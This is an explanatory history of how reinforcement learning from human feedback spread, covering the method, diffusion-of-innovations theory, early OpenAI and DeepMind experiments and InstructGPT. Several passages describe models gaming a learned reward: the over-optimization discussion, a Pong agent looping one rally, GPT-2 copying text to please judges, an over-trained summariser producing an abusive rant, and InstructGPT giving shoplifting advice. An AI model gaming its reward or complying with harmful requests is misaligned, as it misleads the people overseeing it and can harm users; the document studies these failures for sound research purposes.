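# How reinforcement learning from human feedback spread across AI developers

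## How RLHF works and how the spread of a technique is studied

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those choices. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method came out of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its early experiments, in 2017, involved simulated robots and Atari games. In 2022 the American company OpenAI used it to train a commercial language model, and by the end of 2023 it was standard practice among developers of chat models, including OpenAI's direct competitors.

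Several explanations fit that history. Developers may have adopted RLHF because it made better products, because it suited the training they already did, because OpenAI's ChatGPT had visibly succeeded with it, because others had published the recipe, or because people who knew the method changed employers. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of the method, since a few of its technical features made it easier or harder to copy. It also requires terms for describing how new practices spread, which sociologists have been developing since the 1940s.

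### The three steps of RLHF

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but answers questions badly. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, correctly continues with George W. Bush but then moves on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into something useful, and RLHF is one part of it.

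The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write example answers to prompts (the requests a user might type), and the model learns to imitate those answers. For InstructGPT, the 2022 commercial model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts in this step and hired 40 contractors to supply examples and judgments (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

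A model can learn a lot by imitating examples, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses in this approach, based on work with summaries of Reddit posts. Imitation training doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones, so inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym both count only as departures from the example. The model also learns to copy poor examples along with good ones.

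In the second step, people judge answers instead of writing them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, so the data accumulate quickly. Developers then train a reward model on these preference data. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the supervised model, adding a final layer that produces one numerical score for the whole answer.

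The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. It does this by reducing the loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's choice. When A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the judge picks A and 1.31 if the judge picks B. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point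 by setting the average score of the human-written summaries in their data to 0.

Predicting a probability makes sense because judges disagree. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a set of comparisons, and the hired labelers agreed with the researchers on 77%. If judges split 73 to 27 over a pair of answers, the score gap that best fits the split is about 1. The scores also reflect the judges' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they don't claim to have captured human values in general.

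In the third step, the language model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The best-known version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. Nobody has to write or judge answers at this stage, and the roughly 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT this way had no human labels.

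Run without restraint, the third step tends to spoil the model. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgment, fitted to a limited sample of answers, and a language model that chases its scores hard enough will come upon answers that score well and that people dislike. Researchers call this over-optimization. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

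total reward = r − β · ln(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's score, p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β is a number the developer sets. Suppose β is 0.1. Answer A scores 2.0 and is now 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the total is 1.7. Answer B scores 2.5 but is now 22,000 times as likely. The logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 1.0 and the total is 1.5, and training favours A. If β were 0.02, the totals would be 1.94 for A and 2.3 for B, and training would favour B. A fifty-token answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely if each token becomes only 22% more likely, because the factors multiply.

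Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Lambert explains that a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model. RLHF takes much more work than supervised fine-tuning. The PPO recipe of Stiennon and colleagues uses four networks: the model being trained, the reward model, a third network of the same size that estimates how well an answer is likely to score, and the original supervised model, which supplies p₀. It also needs a staff of judges. A developer considering RLHF in 2022 had to believe that the gain would justify the extra work.

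### How new practices spread

The standard account of such decisions is *Diffusion of Innovations*, which the American communication scholar Everett Rogers first published in 1962. The fifth edition (Rogers, 2003) defines diffusion as the process by which people communicate an innovation through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is anything that seems new to the potential adopter, regardless of its age. RLHF was therefore still an innovation in 2023 to a company that had never tried it, even though the technique was six years old.

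His model case is hybrid seed corn. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities and found that all but two had adopted the new seed between 1928 and 1941. Adoption followed an S-shaped curve, reaching 10% after five years and 40% after eight, then levelling off as fewer hold-outs remained. The average farmer adopted the seed about nine years after hearing of it. Most first heard of it from a salesman, but their neighbours persuaded them to use it. Researchers have repeatedly found this pattern, in which people learn of an innovation through impersonal channels but decide to adopt it because of peers they trust. For RLHF, the rough counterparts are published papers and colleagues who have used the technique before.

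Rogers explains differences in the speed of adoption by five perceived attributes of a practice. Relative advantage is how much better a practice seems than the one it replaces, whether in money, prestige, convenience or satisfaction. For RLHF, the earlier practice was supervised fine-tuning alone. Relative advantage can change as adoption proceeds. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* gives the example of a shop that delivers by van while its competitors still use a horse and cart. The van is an advantage until everyone has one, after which it is just a cost of doing business. Early and late adopters of the same technique may therefore have different motives.

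Compatibility is how well a practice fits the adopter's existing methods, needs and values. Rogers considers it and relative advantage the most important of the five. RLHF was compatible with what many developers were already doing, since it starts from a fine-tuned model and they already had one. Complexity, which is how hard a practice seems to understand and use, made RLHF less attractive. Lambert says that reinforcement learning requires far more infrastructure than supervised fine-tuning or the simpler preference methods.

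Trialability is how easily an adopter can test a practice on a small scale. The Iowa farmers all planted hybrid corn on part of their land first. A developer can do something similar by training a small model. Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) when OpenAI's largest model, GPT-3, had 175 billion. The last attribute, observability, is how visible the results are to people who have not yet adopted the practice. Solar water heaters in California cluster on particular city blocks, presumably because neighbours can see them on the roof. A training method isn't visible in this way, and Rogers notes that innovations consisting almost purely of information tend to spread slowly for this reason, and that researchers have trouble tracing them. Outsiders could see that a chatbot trained with RLHF behaved well, but they had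 to infer or read how it had been trained.

A practice can have a large objective advantage and still take a long time to spread. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of his four ships. They stayed healthy, while on the other three ships 110 of 278 men had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. To explain the delay, Rogers points to rival remedies, each with its own supporters, and to the modest standing of James Lind, the naval physician who repeated the experiment in 1747. A general dislike of novelty cannot explain it, because the navy readily accepted new ships and guns during the same period.

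People may also adopt a practice for reasons unrelated to its purpose. A health worker in the Peruvian village of Los Molinas spent two years urging some 200 families to boil their drinking water, and eleven did. One woman who boiled her water did not know about germs. She did it because she considered herself sick, and local custom classed boiled water as "hot" and proper for the sick. Her water was safer as a result, but her neighbours, who thought themselves well, had no reason to copy her. Similarly, a developer that adopted RLHF because users liked the result may have made its models somewhat safer, but its decision would be poor evidence that it was interested in safety.

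Adopters often change what they adopt, which Rogers calls re-invention. He overlooked it at first. As a doctoral student in 1954, he listened to an Iowa farmer describe at length the peculiar ways he used a new weed spray, then recorded him simply as an adopter. Later studies that measured re-invention found a good deal of it, and found that practices which allow it spread faster and last longer. RLHF allows a great deal of re-invention, because developers can change who judges, what the judges look for, which algorithm trains the model, or whether to use a reward model at all.

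### Innovations that prevent something

Preventive innovations, such as seat belts, vaccination and insurance, spread slowly almost regardless of their merits. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) observes that people usually have to adopt them now to avoid an unwanted condition later, and that they spread slowly partly because the reward comes late. The benefit is also hard to show to others, because when prevention works, nothing happens. This was true of lemon juice on ships where nobody had scurvy.

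Kuperstein Blasco (2023), in *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention*, finds that preventive innovations have problems with nearly all five attributes. Their relative advantage is less tangible, the delay makes them harder to try and observe, the chain from cause to effect is complicated, and compatibility depends on whether the adopter cares about prevention. Her own results are more encouraging. In surveys about solar panels, believing that the panels help limit climate change made people more inclined to adopt them. But this finding concerns intentions, and solar panels also lower their owners' electricity bills.

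RLHF has the same two kinds of benefit, one distant and one immediate. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that longer-term worries about misaligned AI were part of their motive, because although a summary that invents a fact does little harm, more powerful systems could make subtler and more serious mistakes. To that extent the method was preventive, but it also immediately produced summaries that people preferred. A developer could adopt it for the immediate benefit without considering the distant one. In that case, the speed with which RLHF spread is weak evidence of how well a safety technique with only a distant benefit would spread. This is the main reason to ask why each developer adopted it.

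### What counts as adoption

Rogers defines adoption as a decision to make full use of an innovation rather than just try it. The typical corn farmer he describes took three or four years to go from a trial plot to planting all his corn acreage with hybrid seed. A research paper on RLHF is comparable to the trial plot. In the cases that follow, a developer counts as having adopted RLHF when it regularly uses the method in models it releases. An experiment on an unreleased model does not count, however influential it was.

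The other difficulty is deciding what counts as RLHF. Rogers observed that new practices often spread in clusters, and that researchers go wrong when they treat each practice separately. Farmers in the Green Revolution, for example, took up new seed, fertiliser, pesticide and closer planting together. RLHF also spread as part of a cluster. Lambert divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning, a preference stage, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct, in place of a learned preference. RLHF is only one method for the preference stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. For each case, this report therefore gives two counts, one of RLHF in the strict sense and one of all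 preference training.

| What the developer does after supervised fine-tuning | How it counts |
|---|---|
| Trains a reward model on human comparisons, then applies reinforcement learning against it | RLHF, and so also preference training |
| Trains a reward model, then only fine-tunes on the answers it scores highest | Preference training |
| Trains directly on preference data, as in DPO | Preference training |
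| Takes all its comparisons from an AI judge | Preference training |
| Rewards only answers that pass an automatic check | Neither |

A single count of developers using RLHF would depend on how broadly the term is defined. If a developer replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, a broad count would show no change, while a narrow count would suggest that the developer had given up on human preferences when it had changed only the algorithm. El Malouf and Bahemia (2023), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a review of the theory, distinguish people who abandon a practice for something better from those who abandon it because it disappointed them. Telling which of these happened to RLHF requires both counts. According to Lambert, RLHF took up much of the interest in post-training as a whole in early 2023, so a passing mention of it in a developer's announcement from that period is weak evidence of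 the full procedure.

### What the evidence can show

Research papers and model documentation both give incomplete evidence of how RLHF spread. Research papers describe methods in detail, but often for models that nobody outside the company ever used, and the researchers want to show an improvement. Model documentation, such as the technical report that accompanies a release, covers the released model but tends to be brief about training. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex recent models have not released full details of how they trained them. A developer that doesn't mention RLHF may therefore still have used it.

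Staff accounts in interviews or essays are often the only direct evidence of motive, but they are also the least reliable evidence. El Malouf and Bahemia list faulty recall among the standing criticisms of diffusion research, since people misremember when and why they adopted something. After a success as large as ChatGPT, some people have probably also embellished their accounts. Staff moves are better documented. For example, a footnote in the InstructGPT paper records that Amanda Askell had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, by the time the paper appeared. Such moves show a route by which knowledge could have travelled, but establishing whether it did, and whether it mattered, requires other evidence.

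RLHF had a visible advantage, a good fit with existing practice, published instructions, a famous product and a supply of experienced people, and most of these arrived within about two years. Even perfect records of this one success could not show which of them were necessary. To find out, one would want to compare RLHF with techniques that had some of these advantages and failed to spread, but such comparisons are rare in diffusion research. *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers*, a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, cites a tally from Rogers of diffusion publications, in which 58% of the work is about which members of a group adopt early and about 1% is about why some innovations spread faster than others.

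The number of developers that adopted RLHF doesn't help much either. They read the same papers, hired from the same small pool and watched the same product launch, so ten of them are far from ten independent trials. Ryan and Gross had a similar problem in Iowa. They were sure that farmers were copying one another, but they had not asked any farmer whom he learned from. The theory has another gap when the adopters are rival companies. El Malouf and Bahemia point out that it lacks specific variables for forces such as common standards, sunk costs and the pressure to use what everyone else already uses.

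Dates and the order of events can at least rule out some explanations for why a particular developer adopted RLHF. If a company was already training with RLHF before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ChatGPT cannot be the reason it started. Access to a published method was evidently not enough for a company that had it for most of a year but adopted RLHF only after ChatGPT.

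## Experiments at OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 to 2020

In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, announced that they had taught a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people which of two short clips looked better. They published the method straight away, but much work remained before it could produce a language model that anyone would pay for. OpenAI did most of that work in two further projects, published in 2019 and 2020, and nobody sold a language model trained this way until 2022.

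### Earlier work on learning from preferences

People had already been training software by giving it feedback for some years. Lambert starts his history with TAMER, a system that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone described in 2009. A person scored the actions of an agent (a program that acts in some environment), the system learned to predict the scores, and the agent used the predictions to decide what to do. In 2012 two groups tried comparisons instead of scores. Riad Akrour and colleagues used comparisons of whole performances, while Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short segments. In the Wilson study, a computer program made the comparisons instead of a person.

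All of this work was small in scale. Akrour's moving systems had four degrees of freedom, and the researchers had to list by hand the features that a good performance might depend on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that their basic approach was the same as Akrour's. Their contribution was to make it work with the large neural networks that had recently learned to play Atari games. Those networks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to mark all of it would have cost far too much. With a reward model, people had to judge only a tiny sample.

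### Backflips and Atari games

In the 2017 system, the agent kept practising while a person compared pairs of its clips, each one or two seconds long, and the reward model learned from the answers. The person could choose one clip, call them equal or decline to compare them. The researchers trained several reward models and had the person compare the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this gave worse results than picking pairs at random.

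The judges for most tasks were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons for a robotics task took less than an hour. On eight such tasks, agents trained on comparisons did nearly as well as agents that could see the simulator's own score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm, which rarely overtook another car by chance, because the judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow. Each result with human judges came from a single training run, so the differences between games may be partly luck.

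In all these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers also taught behaviours for which no score existed. A backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour, running on one leg took 800 comparisons, and keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro took about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results are weaker evidence that untrained people could teach an agent something new.

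A failure by Christiano and colleagues influenced the later projects. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent soon behaved in ways unlike anything in the reward model's training data. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent improves.

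About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of human work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage. The computing for an Atari game cost about $25, so human judgment no longer cost far more than the rest of the experiment.

### The motive, and a language model that didn't work

Both laboratories presented the result as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) called it a step towards safe AI because people would no longer have to write down a goal for the system, and a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind (2017) gave the same reason.

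More specifically, Paul Christiano wanted to show other researchers that training on human evaluations was practical. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he saw such training as the simplest plausible route to alignment, but expected the simple version to run into serious trouble because people can't always tell whether an action is good. He wanted to work on remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical, so they had no interest in problems that would arise only if it worked. He considered using computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

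Christiano recalled this several years later, in an essay defending the work against critics in his own field, but the papers of the time support his account. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) cited amplification and debate, two of the more ambitious schemes for supervising AI, as a reason for moving to language.

The move to language was slow. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype on an LSTM, a type of neural network used for language before the transformer, the design behind current models. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype with AI assistance around the end of that year. Both estimates, he writes, were about 2.5 times too optimistic. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving,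 who had joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team to work on language. The team had to build much of its own software for handling large models because colleagues were developing GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at the same time.

Research on games continued in 2018, when Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues published a version of the method for Atari that learned from demonstrations as well as preferences. According to Lambert, researchers also began in this period to propose reward models as a general way to study alignment. Neither the Atari work nor these proposals brought the method closer to a product.

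### GPT-2 learns to copy

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They penalised the model for drifting from its starting version, a method they took from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for music and dialogue. Lambert credits the Ziegler paper with formalising much of the vocabulary that RLHF researchers still use.

The easier tasks were about style. The model continued a passage from a book, and people picked the happiest of four continuations or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 choices, judges preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference. Judges also preferred the model trained for happiness to one trained to score well on an automatic sentiment detector 77% of the time, which was direct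 evidence that human judgments were worth collecting.

Summaries were harder. The team collected up to 60,000 choices each for Reddit posts and news articles. Judges then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues were right to find these figures worrying, because the model was mostly copying. It copied 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries word for word from the source. A program that took the first three sentences of each text beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and by 60% to 40% on news.

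Copying's one merit was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 and 29 accurate from the model trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had only imitated human summaries. In their instructions, they told judges to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. GPT-2 already produced some copied summaries, which were accurate, and reinforcement learning made them more common.

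Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the judges disliked summaries written by people because some judges were just checking for copied text, which is much quicker than reading for sense. Two of the researchers, choosing separately, agreed on the best of four summaries about 60% of the time. A researcher and a hired judge agreed only about 40% of the time, when random picking would give 25%. The reinforcement learning had worked, but it had taught the model to satisfy standards that the researchers didn't share.

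Because of the lesson from Pong, the team kept the reward model up to date by collecting choices continuously during training, through the data-labelling company Scale AI. This was partly why poor judgments got through. By the time Scale's checks identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already been trained on some of that worker's answers. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the whole system.

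During one training run, a bug introduced by a code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty that kept the model's language natural. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. The bug didn't halt the run, and the researchers, who were asleep, discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt a production line.

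Ziegler and colleagues called their results mixed and named data quality as the limiting factor. The code they released worked with a much smaller GPT-2 of 124 million parameters and left out continuous data collection.

### Better judges

In the next project, Stiennon and colleagues again used Reddit summaries but changed most of the rest of the setup. They collected almost the same number of human judgments as the earlier project, but each carried less information because people chose between two summaries instead of four.

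| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained with feedback | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point for summaries | Mainly the base model | A model already fine-tuned on human summaries |
| Human judgments | Up to 60,000 for each set of texts | 64,832, all on Reddit posts |
| Timing of collection | Continuous, during training | In large batches, between training runs |
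| Contact with judges | Written instructions and about 100 examples, passed on by Scale | Training, feedback, a chat room and video calls |

Collecting feedback in batches let the team get fresh feedback and still check each batch carefully before retraining the reward model. It also let them work on one component without running the others.

OpenAI again recruited labelers through Scale, along with another labelling service and a freelancing site, but it changed how it worked with them. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which removed an obvious reason to rush. New contractors went through paid training in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before reading the post being summarized, they wrote down what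 each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers. The earlier gap in agreement between labelers and researchers disappeared.

The results were much better. Judges preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that was trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries. In a separate test, labelers gave a perfect score to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. It also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news, despite having no such training.

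Better judges probably account for much of the improvement, but the experiment can't show how much. In 2019 the judges had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human summary 97% of the time; in 2020 this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit. That suggests the judging had changed, although Stiennon and colleagues had also removed many poor human summaries from the comparison. They also found that discarding the less reliable labelers' work did not improve the reward model. Managing the labelers may therefore have helped more by teaching them all the same standard than by removing the less reliable ones.

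The reward model still favoured longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. When the researchers deliberately pushed training too far, the reward model's scores eventually became the opposite of human preferences. One over-trained model summarized a 28-year-old's post asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics as a misspelt, abusive rant about a "dude" who kept putting off his hobby.

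Christiano writes that this project polished the result until it "seemed to be production-ready". He doesn't give his reasons, but the paper suggests several. A model trained with the method now beat a much larger one, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. The skill carried over to texts the model had not been trained on, and other teams could follow the staged procedure. Some of the group began applying the method to OpenAI's products, an effort Ryan Lowe came to lead. Stiennon and colleagues were more cautious about their own summarisers, recommending that no one release them to users without first thoroughly studying the possible harms.

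### Why no one used it commercially before 2021

OpenAI launched its first commercial product in June 2020, a service through which other companies could use its language models (Vanian, 2020). OpenAI (2020) said that customers could tune the models on examples or through "human feedback provided by users or labelers". So the company already saw commercial value in human feedback three months before the summarisation paper appeared. But this was an option offered to customers, and is not evidence that OpenAI regularly trained its released models that way.

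The lack of a product explains little about other companies. Google had plenty of products and owned the laboratory that co-wrote the 2017 paper. For a company like that, the weakness of the available language models is a better explanation, at least until 2019. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, and GPT-2 without further training wrote accurate summaries in only 6 of 30 attempts on each set of texts. Amodei later said that OpenAI had scaled up its language models because the early ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller of the 2020 models was less than twice the size of the 2019 one and still produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones. It also had better pretraining, a better starting point and better judges, so a more patient effort on a slightly larger GPT-2 might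 have achieved some of the same improvement.

Missing infrastructure delayed OpenAI itself, since Irving's team had to build its tools before it could run its experiments. OpenAI had those tools by 2020, but an outside company would still have had to build its own, recruit and train judges, and find the computing power. Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

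The doubt about the expense of human judgments lasted longer. In the 2017 paper's experiments with simulated robots and games, an hour or so of a person's time was often enough. Language took thousands of hours of labelers' time, plus a good deal of the researchers' own. Stiennon and colleagues also did not test whether spending the same money on well-written example summaries, and training a model to imitate them, would work as well, because it would have cost too much. Their imitation-trained models had learned from summaries written by Reddit users. A company reading the paper in late 2020 could see that RLHF beat imitating cheap examples, but not whether it beat imitating good ones. Christiano himself wrote in 2023 that imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes.

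The people who understood the method best were also not trying to sell it. Christiano saw a working version of RLHF as the starting point for harder alignment problems. After the summarisation project, part of his team moved on to tasks where people needed AI help to judge the answer. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

RLHF was not convincingly ready for language until September 2020, so a usable technique went unused for less than the five years between the backflip and the first commercial model. By that September, OpenAI had a product, a trained workforce of judges and a team that wanted to put the method into use, and it did so in under two years.

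## InstructGPT, the first commercial use

In January 2022 OpenAI made a new family of models, InstructGPT, the default on its commercial service. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. The previous default, GPT-3, was a base model, and base models often treat an instruction as a passage to continue. OpenAI gave the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT started explaining that people went to the moon.

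Ouyang and colleagues released their paper on the same day (AIwire, 2022). It compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning alone, the comparison that mattered to developers deciding whether to adopt RLHF. But OpenAI later disclosed that for most of 2022 its customers were using different models from those in the paper, trained on the same human feedback without reinforcement learning.

### Prompts from customers

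OpenAI already had a product, so it had a steady supply of real requests from customers. These requests made up a small part of the prompts for the first training step, most of the prompts for the second and all of them for the third.

| Training step | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 |
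| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote most of the first set because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, presumably having learned that it handled them badly. The labelers invented some tasks, wrote some instructions with several worked examples attached, and based other prompts on the uses people had described when they applied for access to the service. The set was less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers made several prompts from a single instruction by attaching different examples to it.

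OpenAI fine-tuned a first instruction-following model on this kind of material and released it on the service in beta in January 2021. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic* describes this stage as a pilot with selected customers. In the later steps, the researchers used the instructions these customers typed. They took prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where a notice warned users that OpenAI might train on what they wrote. They also removed personal details and accepted no more than about 200 prompts from each user.

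The resulting data reflected what people wanted from the service. About 46% of customers' prompts were requests for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions, 11% were requests for ideas and 8% were conversation. Meanwhile, academic researchers were teaching models to follow instructions with large public collections of language tasks, such as FLAN and T0. These collections were weighted towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and questions with a known answer. Such tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. A rival copying the training method from the paper would still have had to find its own prompts.

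Before hiring about 40 contractors as labelers, OpenAI tested how well they recognised offensive text, answered sensitive prompts and agreed with the researchers' rankings. Nineteen of them later answered a survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. For each prompt, a labeler scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked them, which gave up to 36 pairs to compare. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when it was collecting training data, but to reverse that priority in the final evaluation.

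### What the labelers preferred

In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

Experienced users could get better answers from GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which begins with a few examples of instructions followed well. To make the comparison fair to GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt of this kind, and the team used the best one they found. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

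Ouyang and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT was favored because it had learned the labelers' own tastes, or because customers had written the test prompts for an earlier version of it. Labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. It is less clear that the labelers, who were contractors, shared the customers' preferences. They had to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted, and to save money OpenAI usually had only one labeler compare each set of answers.

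The results on safety were mixed. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should rely only on the text supplied, InstructGPT's output contained invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the difference disappeared.

InstructGPT was not significantly less biased than GPT-3. The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model would assign both versions the same probability. Instructing InstructGPT to be respectful made its probabilities more uneven.

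InstructGPT also obeyed instructions that it should have refused. It answered a question about stealing from a grocery store with a paragraph of practical advice, and when the researchers told it to be offensive, it was more toxic than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues describe this obedience as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. It is unsurprising, since labelers put helpfulness first in the training data.

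### What reinforcement learning added

InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 came from supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so comparing the two models overstates the effect of RLHF alone. Many developers in 2022 would have done supervised fine-tuning anyway. For them, the relevant figure is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a model of the same size trained only to imitate the labelers' example answers.

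Supervised fine-tuning had probably already brought a gain of similar size. Labelers rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3, but the FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with the supervised model, and the T0 model won 27%. Plain GPT-3 would presumably have done no better, so the supervised model would have beaten it at least 70% of the time. A developer that stopped after supervised fine-tuning would therefore have kept much of the improvement.

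The supervised step also accounts for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. When instructed to be respectful, GPT-3 averaged 0.233 on an automatic measure of toxicity, the supervised model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196. With no instruction, the supervised model was the least toxic, although Ouyang and colleagues suspected that some of its answers were very short or degenerate.

By an automatic measure, reinforcement learning contributed much more to truthfulness than supervised training did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers both true and informative, compared with 27% for the supervised model and 69% for InstructGPT. The researchers acknowledge that this grader exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. When people graded the answers, the improvement over GPT-3 was significant but small.

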